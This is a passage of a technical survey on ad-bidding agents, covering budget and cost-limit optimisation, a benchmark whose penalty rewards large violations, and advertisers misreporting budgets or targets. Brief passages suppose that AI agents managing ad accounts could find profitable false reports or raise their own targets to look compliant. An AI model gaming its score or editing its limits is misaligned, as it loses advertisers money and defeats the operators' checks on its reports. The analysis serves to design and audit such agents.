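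Several ads often reach the same person before a purchase, which makes it hard to tell which one worked. In *Incrementality Bidding via Reinforcement Learning under Mixed and Delayed Reward*, Badanidiyuru, Feng and colleagues (2022) treat each ad as a temporary boost to the person's rate of buying. Their algorithm learns how quickly the boosts fade, then uses the timing of purchases to separate one ad's effect from another's. To keep the problem manageable, they assume that an ad's effect depends on the time since the last ad but not on the rest of the person's history.

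The paper proves that, for T users who each have H chances to see an ad, the algorithm's total regret grows no faster than H²√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average regret per user therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly. The paper puts H at around 50 and T in the millions. With a million users, H²/√T is 2.5 per user. If a sale counts as 1, that is far more than any ad is likely to add. The guarantee becomes useful only with many more users than that, and they must all respond to ads in the same way while the agent learns.

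## Setting budgets and cost limits

An agent that counts the right sales can still pay too much for them. A budget limits its total spending, and a target CPA or target ROAS limits its average cost, but neither limits what it pays for any single sale.

### The constrained bidding problem

Let s be the predicted sales from an ad (0.1 for a 10% chance of a sale) and p the price of winning it. Given a budget B and a target CPA T, the agent picks the ads to win so as to

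maximise total s, subject to total p ≤ B and total p ≤ T × total s.

Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2023) solve a version of this problem in *A Field Guide for Pacing Budget and ROS Constraints*, using a Lagrange multiplier for each limit. The multiplier μ is the number of extra sales that one more dollar of budget would bring, and λ is the number that one more dollar of slack in the cost limit would bring. If a limit does not restrict the agent, its multiplier is zero.

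Winning an ad brings s sales and uses p dollars of budget. It also changes the slack in the cost limit by Ts − p, because each sale allows another T dollars of spending. Measured in sales, the net gain is

s + λ(Ts − p) − μp = (1 + λT)s − (μ + λ)p.

The ad is worth winning if this is positive, which means that p is below

(1 + λT)/(μ + λ) × s.

In a second-price auction for a single space, an agent that bids this amount wins exactly the ads worth winning. The bid multiplier is the factor in front of s, and it is the same for every ad. If only the budget matters, the multiplier is 1/μ, so an agent whose last dollar buys 0.05 sales bids $20 per predicted sale. If only the cost limit matters, it is T + 1/λ, the rule from Aggarwal and colleagues given earlier. In a first-price auction, the agent has to shade its bid further, as *Bidding Agent Design in the LinkedIn Ad Marketplace* (2022) shows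 for the budget-only case.

The agent learns μ and λ from feedback, often through two separate services. The platform controls the budget, and a bidding tool, sometimes from another company, controls the average cost. Balseiro and colleagues compare three ways of combining the two controls. One service can compute μ and λ together. Two services can each compute a multiplier, with the lower one setting the bid. Or the cost service can pass its bid to the budget service, which reduces it.

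The first two arrangements work about equally well. Over n auctions, both the overshoot of the cost limit and the value lost grow no faster than √n, so they become negligible per auction. With the third arrangement, the overshoot, the lost value, or both can grow in proportion to n. This is probably because the average cost falls when the budget service lowers the bids, and the cost service then raises them again. An advertiser who connects an outside bidding tool to a platform's own budget control may end up with the third arrangement without choosing it.

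### How cheap sales pay for expensive ones

Suppose the target CPA is $10, the first 100 sales cost $5 each and the next 100 cost $15 each. Together, the 200 sales cost $2,000, an average of $10, so the agent buys them all. The formula gives the same answer, since each $15 sale uses up $5 of slack, which makes λ 0.2 and the bid 10 + 1/0.2 = $15 per predicted sale. If a sale is worth $10 to the advertiser, the first 100 sales make $500 and the next 100 lose $500, leaving no profit.

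A limit on marginal cost, the cost of each additional sale, prevents this. With a marginal limit of $10, the agent buys the first 100 sales and stops. In a second-price auction for a single space, the advertiser can impose the limit by fixing the multiplier at 10. A target CPA of $5 would also have stopped the agent at 100 sales, but only an advertiser who knew the prices in advance could have chosen it. False targets also have other effects on an auction.

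In other auctions, a limit on the bid does not limit marginal cost. If an agent in a first-price auction raises its bid from $5 to $8 per predicted sale and wins 200 sales instead of 100, its total cost rises from $500 to $1,600. Each extra sale costs $11, more than the $8 bid, because the agent also pays $3 more for each of the first 100. In the earlier search example, moving from the lower space to the top one brought 20 more clicks for $440, or $22 each, although the average price per click was $6.

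Average limits remain common because anyone can read an average from an invoice, whereas marginal cost depends on what would have happened at a slightly different bid. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) distinguishes a cost cap, which the average may not exceed, from a target that the average should match. If the average must be exactly $10 per sale, the agent gets the most sales by spending the most money, which also maximises the platform's revenue from that advertiser.

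Some evidence suggests that agents operate where extra sales cost more than the target. In *Constrained Auto-Bidding via Generative Response Modeling*, Yang, Zuo and Kim (2026) relied on this condition for their method to find a unique solution, and checked it on 4,032 forecasts from a simulated market. In about 98% of the forecasts, the predicted marginal cost was above the target at every multiplier the agent could use. An advertiser whose target equals the value of a sale would lose money on each of those extra sales.

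Marginal cost also matters for dividing money between channels. Suppose the next sale costs $15 in one channel and $8 in another. Moving $120 from the first to the second loses 8 sales and gains 15. *HOB* uses this principle to set bids across different types of auction and reports 3.0% more sales value in live tests.

### Limits that apply at the end of a period

A limit on average cost per sale applies over the whole period, so an agent that pays less than the target early can pay more than the target later. Its slack at any moment is the target times the number of sales so far, minus the cost so far. With a $10 target, 100 sales at $5 before noon leave $500 of slack, which the agent can spend on $15 sales in the afternoon. The low morning cost does not make an afternoon sale worth any more to the advertiser.

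Overspending has the opposite effect. After 100 sales at $12, the agent is $200 over, and the next 100 have to average $8. In *A Lightweight MPC Bidding Framework for Brand Auction Ads* (2026), the agent recalculates the cost cap for the remaining time at every interval, then chooses the highest bid that keeps the next interval within both limits. This helps only while enough of the period is left, so an agent that overspends in the last hour cannot recover.

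Shorter periods leave less room to move slack around, but they make the average unreliable. An advertiser who expects two sales a day will have none on about one day in seven, if sales arrive independently, and the cost per sale on that day is infinite. The daily count of sales typically varies by 71% of its average, compared with 27% for the weekly count. Late sales also inflate the measured cost. If only 13% of sales arrive within a day of the ad, as in the earlier example, a true cost of $10 per sale appears to be $75 after one day.

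For such advertisers, platforms often apply the cost limit over a sliding seven-day window, according to *Beyond Single-Episode Optimization* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Each day then belongs to as many as seven windows, and a cheap sale on Monday can offset expensive ones through Sunday. The paper's agent forecasts the coming days, generates several spending plans and scores each plan on every window that includes today, giving less weight to windows that consist mostly of forecasts.

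### When breaking the limit raises the score

Many developers train and compare bidding agents on AuctionNet, a simulated ad market that Su, Huo and colleagues built from a real platform's data (*AuctionNet*, 2024). Its 48 agents compete over periods of 48 steps. More than 1,500 teams used it in a 2024 competition.

The simulator ignores bids that an agent cannot afford, so no agent can exceed its budget. The cost limit is soft, because nobody can calculate the true cost per sale until the bidding ends, as Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Auto-Bidding with Value-Guided Explorations*, explain. An agent may exceed the limit, and the benchmark then reduces its score:

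score = value × min[(target/CPA)^β, 1].

Su and colleagues write that β is "typically set to 3", but later papers, including Gao and colleagues', use 2. With β = 2, an agent can raise its score by losing its advertiser's money. If the target is $10 per sale and a sale is worth $10 to the advertiser, buying 100 sales at $10 each scores 100. Buying 150 sales at an average of $12 loses the advertiser $300, but it scores 150 × (10/12)² = 104 with β = 2, compared with 87 with β = 3.

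In general, an agent that is exactly on target gains from a violation if

growth in sales > (growth in cost per sale)^β,

where both are ratios. A 20% overshoot pays if sales rise by more than 44% with β = 2, or by more than 73% with β = 3. The condition for a single extra sale follows from writing V for total sales and C for total cost. Above the limit, the score is proportional to V^(β+1)/C^β, which rises as long as the next sale costs less than

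(1 + 1/β) × the current average cost.

At an average of $10, this threshold is $15 with β = 2 and $13.33 with β = 3.

The 50 extra sales in the example cost $16 each, which is above both thresholds, yet buying them all raises the score when β = 2. Expensive purchases raise the average cost per sale, and the threshold rises with it, reaching $18 when the average is $12. The first ten extra sales lower the score to 98.9, but it passes 100 after about 28 and keeps climbing, so the penalty deters small violations and rewards large ones.

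A higher β delays this point but doesn't eliminate it. With β = 3, the agent needs about 153 extra sales at $16 each to come out ahead, for a total spend of about $3,450, compared with about $1,450 when β = 2. A hard budget below the total for the chosen β keeps the agent from reaching this point, so the budget and the penalty have to be chosen together.

Published results show that a higher score can go with more violations. Gao and colleagues trained their agent, GAVE, on the penalised score itself, and its core methods won one track of the 2024 competition. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-Bid*, later compared it with another agent, GAS:

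| | GAS | GAVE |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 378.6 | 399.7 |
| Average cost relative to target | 3.4% below | 4.0% above |
| Share of tests over the limit | 37.5% | 47.9% |
| Score | 350.9 | 362.6 |

Choosing between the two agents by score alone would favor GAVE, even though it broke the limit more often. This doesn't prove that GAVE learned to exploit the penalty, since poor forecasts also cause violations. The violation rates also appear to be 18 and 23 out of 48, so the gap could be chance.

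### How newer bidders handle the limit

The simplest change is to include the cost limit in the agent's training. *DRIVE* (2026) describes a bidder in which one model proposes bids and another, called a critic, estimates their value. The bidder often broke the cost limit when the critic was trained only on sales, and did so less often when the critic's training included a penalty for breaking it.

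*C2* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds the limits to the training loss of a decision transformer, a model that learns from past campaigns to predict the next bid multiplier. The loss multiplies each prediction error by (CPA/limit)² if the past campaign exceeded its cost limit, and by the square of the share of its budget that it spent. The stated aim is to make the model favour good campaigns, but the formula as printed appears to do the opposite. A campaign that spent its whole budget and exceeded its cost limit by 20% gets a weight of 1.44, while one that stayed within the limit and spent half its budget gets 0.25. Unless the code differs from the formula, training pushes the model harder to imitate the campaign that exceeded its limit. The loss raised the score of a plain decision transformer from 33.3 to 35.7, but without a violation rate, this result does not show whether the agent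 kept to its limits better or only bought more.

PRO-Bid, the agent of Wu, Deng and colleagues, learns more from past campaigns that stayed within their limits and from those near the Pareto frontier, the set of campaigns for which no other campaign got at least as much value for the same cost or less. It tracks the value still required and the cost still allowed as separate numbers. During training, it tries multipliers close to its current choice, predicts the final cost and value for each, and moves towards those with a better penalised score. Its "regret" is the gain it missed by not choosing them.

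PRO-Bid broke the limit in 22.9% of tests, less than half as often as GAVE, but obtained 2.4% less value. Its lead in score is less certain, because it scored 371.9 to GAVE's 362.6 in the same tests, but GAVE's developers originally reported 376. Tracking cost separately seems to matter, since violations rose to 29% without it. In a seven-day live test on an e-commerce platform, PRO-Bid raised sales value by 7.1% and the rate of compliance with advertisers' limits by 6.2%.

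In *Fine-Tuning Autobidders with Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Safin, Khirianova and colleagues (2026) start from a simple rule for spreading a budget over time and train a small network to adjust it. They run the same simulated campaign 16 times with different adjustments, then update the network to favour those that score above the group's average. Their problem statement includes a limit on cost per click, but the default reward is only the number of clicks.

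The results show that this omission can raise costs. On BAT, a dataset from a classified-ads marketplace, the trained agent won 7,764 clicks at an average cost of 43.90, while a standard feedback controller won 7,179 at 22.88. The total costs imply that the agent's 585 extra clicks cost about 302 each, 13 times the controller's average. The agent's cost per click was lower than the 51.22 of the rule it started from, but its reward gave it no direct reason to reduce that cost.

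Yang and colleagues separate forecasting from control. Their model predicts the remaining traffic and how the multiplier will affect total cost and sales over the rest of the period. A short calculation then finds the highest multiplier that fits the remaining budget and the highest that fits the remaining cost slack. The agent uses the lower of the two and repeats this process at each of the 48 steps.

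Any overshoot is provably bounded by the forecast errors. Frequent recalculation limits the effect of a wrong traffic forecast. With equal traffic at every step, the bound multiplies the traffic error by only about 4.5. Recalculation does not similarly limit the effect of errors in the cost and sales curves, which accumulate over all the traffic. The bound assumes smooth, steadily rising curves and does not guarantee that the forecasts are good.

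| Method | Test setting | Value or score gained | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted training loss, Ding and colleagues | AuctionNet, offline | Score 0.7% to 3.2% above GAVE | Not reported |
| Pareto weighting and regret, Wu and colleagues | AuctionNet and a live test | Score 2.6% above GAVE at full budget; 7.1% more sales value live | 22.9% on AuctionNet; live level not reported |
| Group-relative fine-tuning, Safin and colleagues | Three offline datasets | 1.2% more clicks than its starting rule on BAT | Not reported |
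| Forecasting with bounds, Yang and colleagues | AuctionNet, offline | Score 7.8% above the best rival tested | 6.5%, or 9.8% in changed conditions |

The violation rates are not comparable between papers. A plain decision transformer broke the limit in 45.8% of Wu and colleagues' tests but in 10.8% of Yang and colleagues', so the test setup may explain much of the gap between 22.9% and 6.5%. Yang and colleagues' own tests provide the better evidence on robustness. When they gave rivals larger budgets or tightened the target, their agent's violation rate rose by 3.3 percentage points and the decision transformer's by 17.9.

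AuctionNet also assumes that sale predictions are accurate, which removes one of the main reasons bidding agents exceed cost limits in practice. Gains over a well-tuned live system can be much smaller than benchmark gains suggest. *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (2026) reports that, in a seven-day test, learned adjustments to the existing controller cut the cost per click by 0.25%, while revenue stayed about the same.

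### Caps on single bids

A fixed cap on each bid is easy to understand and hard for an agent to evade, but it is a poor substitute for a marginal limit. If a sale is worth $10, a click with a 20% chance of a sale is worth $2, and an agent capped at $1 per click may lose it. A click with a 2% chance is worth only 20 cents, but the agent may pay up to $1 for it. A cap of $10 per predicted sale would instead limit the agent to $2 for the first click and 20 cents for the second.

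The fixed cap protects better against a faulty prediction. If the model mistakes a 2% chance of a sale for 50%, the cap of $10 per predicted sale allows a bid of $5, while the fixed cap still limits it to $1. Using both caps therefore makes sense, with the fixed cap set high enough that only bids based on mistaken predictions reach it. Advertisers can't always do this, because platforms such as Microsoft have withdrawn bid caps from some kinds of campaign.

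### Choosing between hard limits, penalties and marginal caps

1. **Set a hard budget first.** The platform, not the agent, should enforce it. It should be an amount the advertiser can afford to lose if every other limit fails, and small enough that a large violation of a soft limit cannot pay.

2. **If the goal is profit, cap marginal cost at the value of an incremental sale.** In a second-price auction for one space, this means fixing the multiplier. Elsewhere the advertiser has to measure marginal cost, for instance by raising the multiplier for a random half of users. If one half yields 10,000 sales for $80,000 and the other 10,500 for $90,000, each extra sale cost $20, although the average rose only from $8.00 to $8.57. The estimate is rough even at this scale. Random variation alone leaves a plausible range of about $13 to $46.

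3. **Use an average limit if the average itself matters,** for example because a contract specifies it. It is safer with a marginal cap on top, so that the agent cannot spend all its slack on expensive sales. The period should be long enough to contain a reasonable number of sales. With 100 sales, random variation is about 10%.

4. **Use a penalty where a small overshoot does less harm than stopping the campaign.** A penalty proportional to the dollars over the limit is safer than AuctionNet's ratio. If the agent loses k points for each dollar over, and gains one point per sale, a further sale above the limit pays only if it costs less than T + 1/k. With a target of $10 and k = 0.5, that threshold is $12, and it stays there however far the agent overspends. The 150 sales at $12 would then score zero.

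5. **If the ratio penalty is unavoidable, calculate what it permits.** To make the threshold equal a marginal cap m when the agent is on target, β has to be T/(m − T), which is 5 for a target of $10 and a cap of $12. Then check the largest violation that the budget allows, because the threshold rises as the agent overspends.

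## Reporting budgets and targets to a bidding agent

The limits in the previous section assume that advertisers enter their real budgets and targets. An advertiser can sometimes get more by entering a lower budget or a stricter target than its real one. This gives its agent less room to buy, but it can still help because its rivals' agents change their bids in response.

### The two-stage game

*Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2024) models reporting as the first stage of a two-stage game. Each advertiser first reports a budget or a target CPA to its autobidder. The autobidders then bid against each other until they reach an equilibrium, in which no autobidder can win more within its reported limit by changing only its own bids. The advertisers maximise value while staying within their real limits. An auction is auto-bidding incentive compatible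 (AIC) if, in every equilibrium, an advertiser does at least as well with an honest report as with any false one.

An advertiser may have a reason to misreport its budget or target even though, in equilibrium, its agent's bids are the best reply to its rivals' current bids, because those rivals' bids also depend on the report. Li and Tang (2022) point out in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* that the runner-up in a second-price auction pays nothing, but its bid sets the winner's price. When a new budget or target changes one agent's bids, it therefore changes what rivals pay and how much they can spend elsewhere. The model assumes that the agents then settle quickly, but according to *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026), an equilibrium can exist without the bidding ever converging to it.

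The advertiser in the first stage need not be a person. Some of the AI agents that now manage ad accounts can edit budgets and targets. An agent that tried different values and kept whichever brought the most sales could find a profitable false report without knowing why it worked. None of the work in this section shows that happening. (An agent scored on staying within its target has an easier option, which is to raise the target.)

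### A smaller budget that can buy more

Alimohammadi and colleagues give an example with two advertisers and four search queries. Each query has one ad space, sold by second-price auction. Advertiser 1 has a budget of $20 and advertiser 2 has $49. Each agent uses one bid multiplier, which cannot exceed 1.

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to advertiser 1 | $2.10 | $40 | $30 | $20 |
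| Value to advertiser 2 | $1 | $20 | $25 | $100 |
| Honest report: advertiser 1 bids (× 0.7) | $1.47 | $28 | $21 | $14 |
| Honest report: advertiser 2 bids (× 0.91) | $0.91 | $18.20 | $22.75 | $91 |
| False report: advertiser 1 bids (× 1) | $2.10 | $40 | $30 | $20 |
| False report: advertiser 2 bids (× 10/46) | $0.22 | $4.35 | $5.43 | $21.74 |

With honest reports, advertiser 1 wins the first two queries, worth $42.10, and pays $0.91 + $18.20 = $19.11. Adding query 3 would bring its bill to $41.86. Advertiser 2 wins the other two for $21 + $14 = $35, and adding query 2 would bring its bill to $63. Neither can afford more, so this is an equilibrium.

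Now advertiser 1 reports a budget of $10. It wins the first three queries, worth $72.10, for exactly $10. Advertiser 2 wins query 4 for $20 and cannot add query 3, because the two together would cost $50, a dollar more than it has. Advertiser 1 gets 71% more value for about half the money. (The paper's text once gives advertiser 2's budget as 40 and misnumbers some queries, but its calculations use 49 and agree with these.)

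In this example, the multipliers 1 and 10/46 are also an equilibrium when advertiser 1 honestly reports $20, so the lie only rules out the $42.10 outcome and does not create the good one. The false report also leaves a second equilibrium, with multipliers of 0.49 and 1, although the paper argues that only one outcome is possible. In this second equilibrium, advertiser 1 wins only query 1, worth $2.10, and cannot afford query 2 with either $10 or $20. Advertiser 2 would need a multiplier above 1 to take query 1 as well. The lie therefore leaves a very good outcome and a very bad one, and nothing in the example determines which the agents will reach.

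Advertiser 2 also has no particular reason to bid as low as the good outcome requires. Once advertiser 1 bids its full values, advertiser 2 wins query 4 for $20 with any multiplier between 0.2 and 1. *GSP Autobidding Equilibria with Few Advertisers or Slots* (2026) uses a stricter definition of equilibrium, in which an agent with money left over must bid its full values. Under that rule, if agents can share a tied query, advertiser 2 in the four-query market bids its full values, advertiser 1 bids half of its own, and they tie at $20 on query 2. Advertiser 1 then gets query 1 and part of query 2, which is 95% with a $20 budget and 45% with a $10 budget.

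| Auction and bidding rule | Value to advertiser 1 if it reports $20 | If it reports $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price, as in the paper | $2.10, $42.10 or $72.10 | $2.10 or $72.10 |
| Second-price, full bids if money is left over | $40.10 | $20.10 |
| First-price, one multiplier per advertiser | $55.70 | $42.10 |

The last row shows a first-price auction with the same budgets and values, again with shared ties and no unspent money. In this auction, advertiser 1 loses about a quarter of its value by lying.

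### Which auctions are AIC

Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that second-price auctions are not AIC, whether advertisers report budgets or targets. The same is true of every other truthful auction that always sells the space, treats bidders alike and picks the same winner if all bids double. First-price auctions are also not AIC if agents can choose each bid separately.

Their first-price proof also shows where the incentive comes from. Take two advertisers with budgets B₁ and B₂ and a very large number of small queries. Each agent bids just enough to win the queries it wants, and the market splits at a cut-off r. Advertiser 1 wins the queries that it values at more than r times what advertiser 2 does. If both spend their whole budgets, then

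B₁/B₂ = r × (advertiser 2's value for the queries advertiser 1 wins) / (advertiser 1's value for the queries advertiser 2 wins).

Usually the right-hand side falls as r rises, because a higher cut-off moves queries from advertiser 1 to advertiser 2. A larger B₁ then means a lower cut-off and more queries for advertiser 1. But if few queries lie near the cut-off, moving it hardly changes which queries each advertiser wins, and the factor r dominates. The right-hand side then rises with r, so a larger B₁ means a higher cut-off and fewer queries for advertiser 1.

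In the paper's example, the same pair of budgets allows three equilibria, and only one has this perverse property. Real agents may seldom stay in such an equilibrium. If each agent raises its multiplier when it underspends and lowers it when it overspends, a short calculation shows that small disturbances push the agents away from it.

The exception is a first-price auction in which each agent must use one multiplier for all its queries. In a first-price auction, rivals can take queries away from a bidder but cannot raise the price of those it keeps. When one advertiser raises its budget, every multiplier in the new equilibrium is at least as high as before. Each rival was already at its limit or at the highest multiplier allowed, so it wins nothing new at the higher prices. Only the advertiser that raised its budget can gain queries, so reporting a falsely low budget cannot help. The same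 argument applies to targets. *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (2026) cites a 2019 evaluation on real data that found advertisers have very little incentive to misreport their values or budgets.

A single multiplier is not the best way to bid in a first-price auction, however, so an advertiser can gain by splitting a campaign. Suppose an advertiser has $6, values each of two queries at $10, and faces rival bids of $1 and $4. One campaign has to bid the same amount on both queries, so winning both would cost just over $8. Two campaigns, with budgets of $1.50 and $4.50, win both for $6. Alimohammadi and colleagues warn that advertisers may split campaigns and give each part a different limit. Li and Tang say that advertisers already create many near-identical campaigns, but do so to protect themselves against unstable results.

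The exception also covers only value maximisers. A profit-maximising advertiser gains from a lower multiplier in a first-price auction for the same reason that the $10 bidder in the first section gained by bidding $6.01. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) studies the choice of multiplier as a game and finds that it can be strategic even when no advertiser has a budget limit.

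### Comparing the worst cases and the best cases

The original AIC test compares the worst result of an honest report with the best result of a false one. A market with several equilibria can fail it even if lying doesn't help on average. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (Liaw and Zhu, 2025) proposes two less strict tests. An auction is risk-averse AIC if the worst equilibrium after an honest report is at least as good for the advertiser as the worst after any false one. It is optimistic AIC if the same holds for the best equilibria. The paper considers only false targets below the true one, since a higher target could make the agent break the advertiser's real limit.

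Liaw and Zhu prove that second-price auctions with target CPAs pass both tests for any number of advertisers if agents can bid separately on each query, and for two advertisers if each agent uses a single multiplier.

This seems to contradict another example by Alimohammadi and colleagues. Advertiser 1 values three queries at $40, $30 and $20, and advertiser 2 values them at $10, $13 and $100. Their true targets allow them to pay up to 60 and 70 cents per dollar of value, respectively. If advertiser 1 reports its target honestly, it can end up with only the first query. If it reports 40 cents instead, that outcome is no longer possible, and it can win the first two queries, worth $70, at 39 cents per dollar of value.

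Both papers can be right because they allow different bids. The example assumes that no agent bids below its full values. Liaw and Zhu allow an agent to bid as little as its target times each value, so advertiser 1 can end up with nothing under either report, for instance if it bids 60% of its values while advertiser 2 bids three times its own. Its best outcome is also the same under either report, at $70. As in the budget example, lying removes only the middle outcome.

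| Auction | Original AIC | Risk-averse and optimistic AIC, for targets |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | No | Yes (with single multipliers, proved for two advertisers) |
| Other truthful auctions described above | No | Open |
| First-price, separate bids | No | Open |
| First-price, single multiplier | Yes | Yes, because the original test is stricter |

Under the newer tests, an advertiser has a reason to report honestly if it considers only the worst or best possible outcome. The tests reveal little about the outcomes in between, which may be the likely ones. The proof for separate bids also relies on winners bidding infinite amounts, which no real agent would do.

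Liaw and Zhu leave out advertisers who have only a budget. Such an advertiser may sensibly bid far below its values to avoid overspending, so bids have no natural lower limit. Its best equilibrium is therefore always one where it wins everything and its rivals bid zero, and its worst is one where it wins nothing. Neither depends on the budget it reports, so it would learn nothing from the tests.

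### A stricter target that wins more

Li and Tang study second-price markets in which every advertiser has a target. They found that one advertiser in a randomly generated market of five bidders and ten goods got more value after cutting its target CPA by 5%.

At first, A shares one good with B. A's stricter target forces it to bid less, but B cannot afford the whole good within its target, so B lowers its bids too. C also lowers its bids, for similar reasons. D, which had been paying prices set by the other three, now pays less and uses the savings to bid more elsewhere. That raises costs for B and C. C gives up its part of a second good to B, and B balances its costs by giving up some of the first good to A. Later, D takes part of the second good and B takes back some of the first, but A still ends up better off.

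Li and Tang report that such cases are not hard to find but are not frequent. To measure the effect of targets at scale, they used bidding data from a large ad platform, with 85,596 bidders and about 3.1 million goods. They picked bidders of all sizes, changed one bidder's target at a time by 2% or 4%, and recalculated the equilibrium. For a quarter of these bidders, a 4% change raised or lowered the value won by more than 15%. At least one bidder gained from a target that was 2% stricter.

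These are simulations based on real data, which include only bidders who had passed the platform's earlier rounds of filtering. They suggest that an agent experimenting with targets would often see large effects. It would less often see an effect in the wrong direction, and it could easily mistake a temporary swing for a wrong-direction effect.

### Why A/B tests mislead

In an A/B test, a platform tries a new rule on a random half of its users or advertisers. As with holdout experiments, the halves must not affect each other, but agents link them by balancing their costs across both. Li and Tang find that both kinds of test give biased results in second-price markets, and that the bias has no consistent direction.

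A test can even get the sign of an effect wrong. Suppose an agent has a target CPA of $10, and users are split into halves A and B, each offering 100 sales at $5 and 100 at $15. Before the test, the agent buys all 400 sales for $4,000. The platform then tests a reserve price that raises the cost of the $5 sales in half B to $9. Each cheap sale is now $5 under target in half A but only $1 under in half B, for a total of $600. That covers the $5 excess on 120 of the $15 sales, which the agent spreads evenly over the halves.

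| | Revenue from this advertiser, old rule | New rule | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test with one target across both halves | $1,400 | $1,800 | +29% |
| Whole market before and after the change | $4,000 | $2,400 | −40% |
| Test with a separate account for each half | $2,000 | $1,200 | −40% |

The test makes the reserve price look profitable because the agent uses slack from half A to make purchases in half B. Giving the agent a separate multiplier and a separate $10 target in each half removes the error. A full test requires every agent in the market to keep separate accounts for the two halves.

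Li and Tang show the same kind of spillover in data from two ad networks on one platform. When they simulated stronger reserve prices on one network, its revenue kept rising after the platform's total had stopped growing, and the extra money came from the other network.

First-price auctions remove some of this interference. When advertisers set only targets and report them honestly, an agent can bid its target times each value without balancing one part of the market against another, but an agent with a budget still has to do so. Tests that divide advertisers rather than users stay biased under either auction rule, because both groups of advertisers compete for the same ad space.

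### Misleading an agent that learns

*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies a related question for a different kind of agent. Each user wants profit and tells the agent what an item is worth, and the agent learns to bid through low-regret trial and error over a long series of identical auctions. The main algorithm, multiplicative weights, keeps a weight for every possible bid, raises the weights of bids that would have earned more, and picks each bid with probability proportional to its weight.

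Suppose two such agents compete in a second-price auction for an item worth $1 to one user and $0.50 to the other. The first agent soon learns to bid above $0.50 and wins every time. The second agent then earns nothing no matter what it bids, so it has no reason to prefer $0.50 to $0.10. Its bids, which set the price, stay spread between zero and $0.50. In simulations the winner paid about $0.27 on average, compared with $0.50 in a textbook second-price auction.

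A user can gain by overstating an item's value to the bidding agent. Suppose the item is worth $0.40 to one user and $0.50 to a rival. If the first user reports honestly, the agent loses nearly every auction. If the first user reports $1 instead, the agent wins at an average price of $0.27, and the user gains about $0.13 each time. The item then goes to the person who values it less. The average price is at least about half of what the rival reports, so the first user loses money by winning if the rival reports well over $0.80.

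In a first-price auction, the winning agent has a reason to lower its bid. Whenever that bid drops below $0.50, the losing agent, whose value is $0.50, can win at a profit, so it learns to bid close to its full value. The price therefore settles near $0.50. A user with a value of $0.40 who reports $1 wins every auction and loses about $0.10 each time. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that when two agents both avoid bids that have done badly in the past and the bidding converges, the higher-value agent wins at about the second price. From their simulations, they conjecture that for agents using multiplicative weights, the result holds without assuming convergence.

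Some first-price formats lack this protection. When Kolumbus and Nisan simulated a first-price auction for two ad spaces between users with equal values, one user did best by exaggerating their value as much as possible and the other by understating theirs. The seller then received 11% of the total value, compared with 31% when both reported honestly.

An agent responds to its rivals' behaviour, but its user can change that behaviour by choosing what to report to the agent. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, illustrate this with two firms that choose how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs 1/2. If both firms report their costs honestly, each agent produces 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36. If one firm tells its agent that a unit costs only 3/8, the agent produces more, the rival's agent cuts back, and the first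 firm earns 1/32. But if the rival lies too and each firm chooses its best report given the other's, both report a cost of 2/5 and earn only 1/50 each, less than if both had been honest.

### Checks for an operator

Nearly all of this evidence is theoretical. Alimohammadi and colleagues give proofs and small examples, as do Liaw and Zhu. Kolumbus and Nisan add simulations, and Li and Tang run simulations on real bidding data. None of these papers measures how often live advertisers or their software gain from false reports, so an operator should treat the problem as possible and test for it.

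The simplest precaution is to keep the real budget and target in a record that the managing agent cannot edit, and to judge results against that record. Otherwise a campaign can appear to succeed only because someone changed its target. The operator should also log every change to a limit and every new campaign, and look for near-identical campaigns with different limits.

To find out whether a stricter target brings more sales, the operator can switch the whole campaign between two targets every few weeks. A small split test cannot measure this gain, because it depends on how rivals respond to the advertiser's bids as a whole. At 1,000 sales a week, sales in two weeks typically differ by about 4.5% by chance alone, so detecting small effects takes many switches. A platform can instead replay recorded auctions with a changed report, as Li and Tang did, as long as it lets every agent adjust.

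An honest report can also be risky if the platform might use it against the advertiser. The previous section recommended capping marginal cost at the value of a sale, but a platform that sees a cap of $10 can infer that the advertiser will still buy at a reserve price of $9.99. *Auctions without commitment in the autobidding world* shows that a profit-maximising bidder who expects the auctioneer to change its rules after seeing the bids earns more with a target CPA than with a marginal cap. An operator who trusts the platform to keep its rules doesn't have this reason to give up the cap.

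Advertisers should gain least from false reports where several of them compete closely for every query. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that first-price and second-price auctions are both AIC for two advertisers whose values rise together across queries in a sufficiently regular way. Under that condition, there are always contested queries near the cut-off, so an advertiser who reports a lower budget loses some of them. Kolumbus and Nisan likewise expect the loss of revenue to shrink when many advertisers take part and their values vary from one auction to the next. In Li and Tang's simulations, results varied less between equilibria in more competitive markets, but they still seemed to react strongly to small changes in the targets.

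## Testing a bidding agent before it enters the market

A bidding agent can find unexpected ways to raise its score even when its reward, limits and budget are well designed. Developers can look for these by replaying recorded auctions, then simulating a market in which rivals react, and finally running a small live trial.

### What a replay leaves out

A replay uses a log of past auctions to calculate what a new agent would have won. In a second-price auction for one ad space, the calculation requires only the highest rival bid, which determines whether the agent wins and what it pays. Advertisers often don't have this number for auctions they lost, but the platform has it for every auction.

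Replay takes few resources and catches agents that overspend or exceed their cost limit. It can also catch agents that exploit errors in predicted sale rates, if it counts recorded sales instead of predicted ones. But sales records only cover ads that actually ran.

The larger problem is that rivals in a replay never react. Suppose a rival with a $100 budget bid $10 for each of 20 identical ads. It won them all at $5, which was the bid of the runner-up, an agent for which each ad is worth $5. The runner-up's developer now tests a version that bids $9. In the replay, this version still loses every auction and pays nothing, so its score does not change. In a live market, the rival would have to pay $9 per ad and would run out of money after 11. The agent would then win the last nine at a reserve price of, say, $1 each, for a gain of $36.

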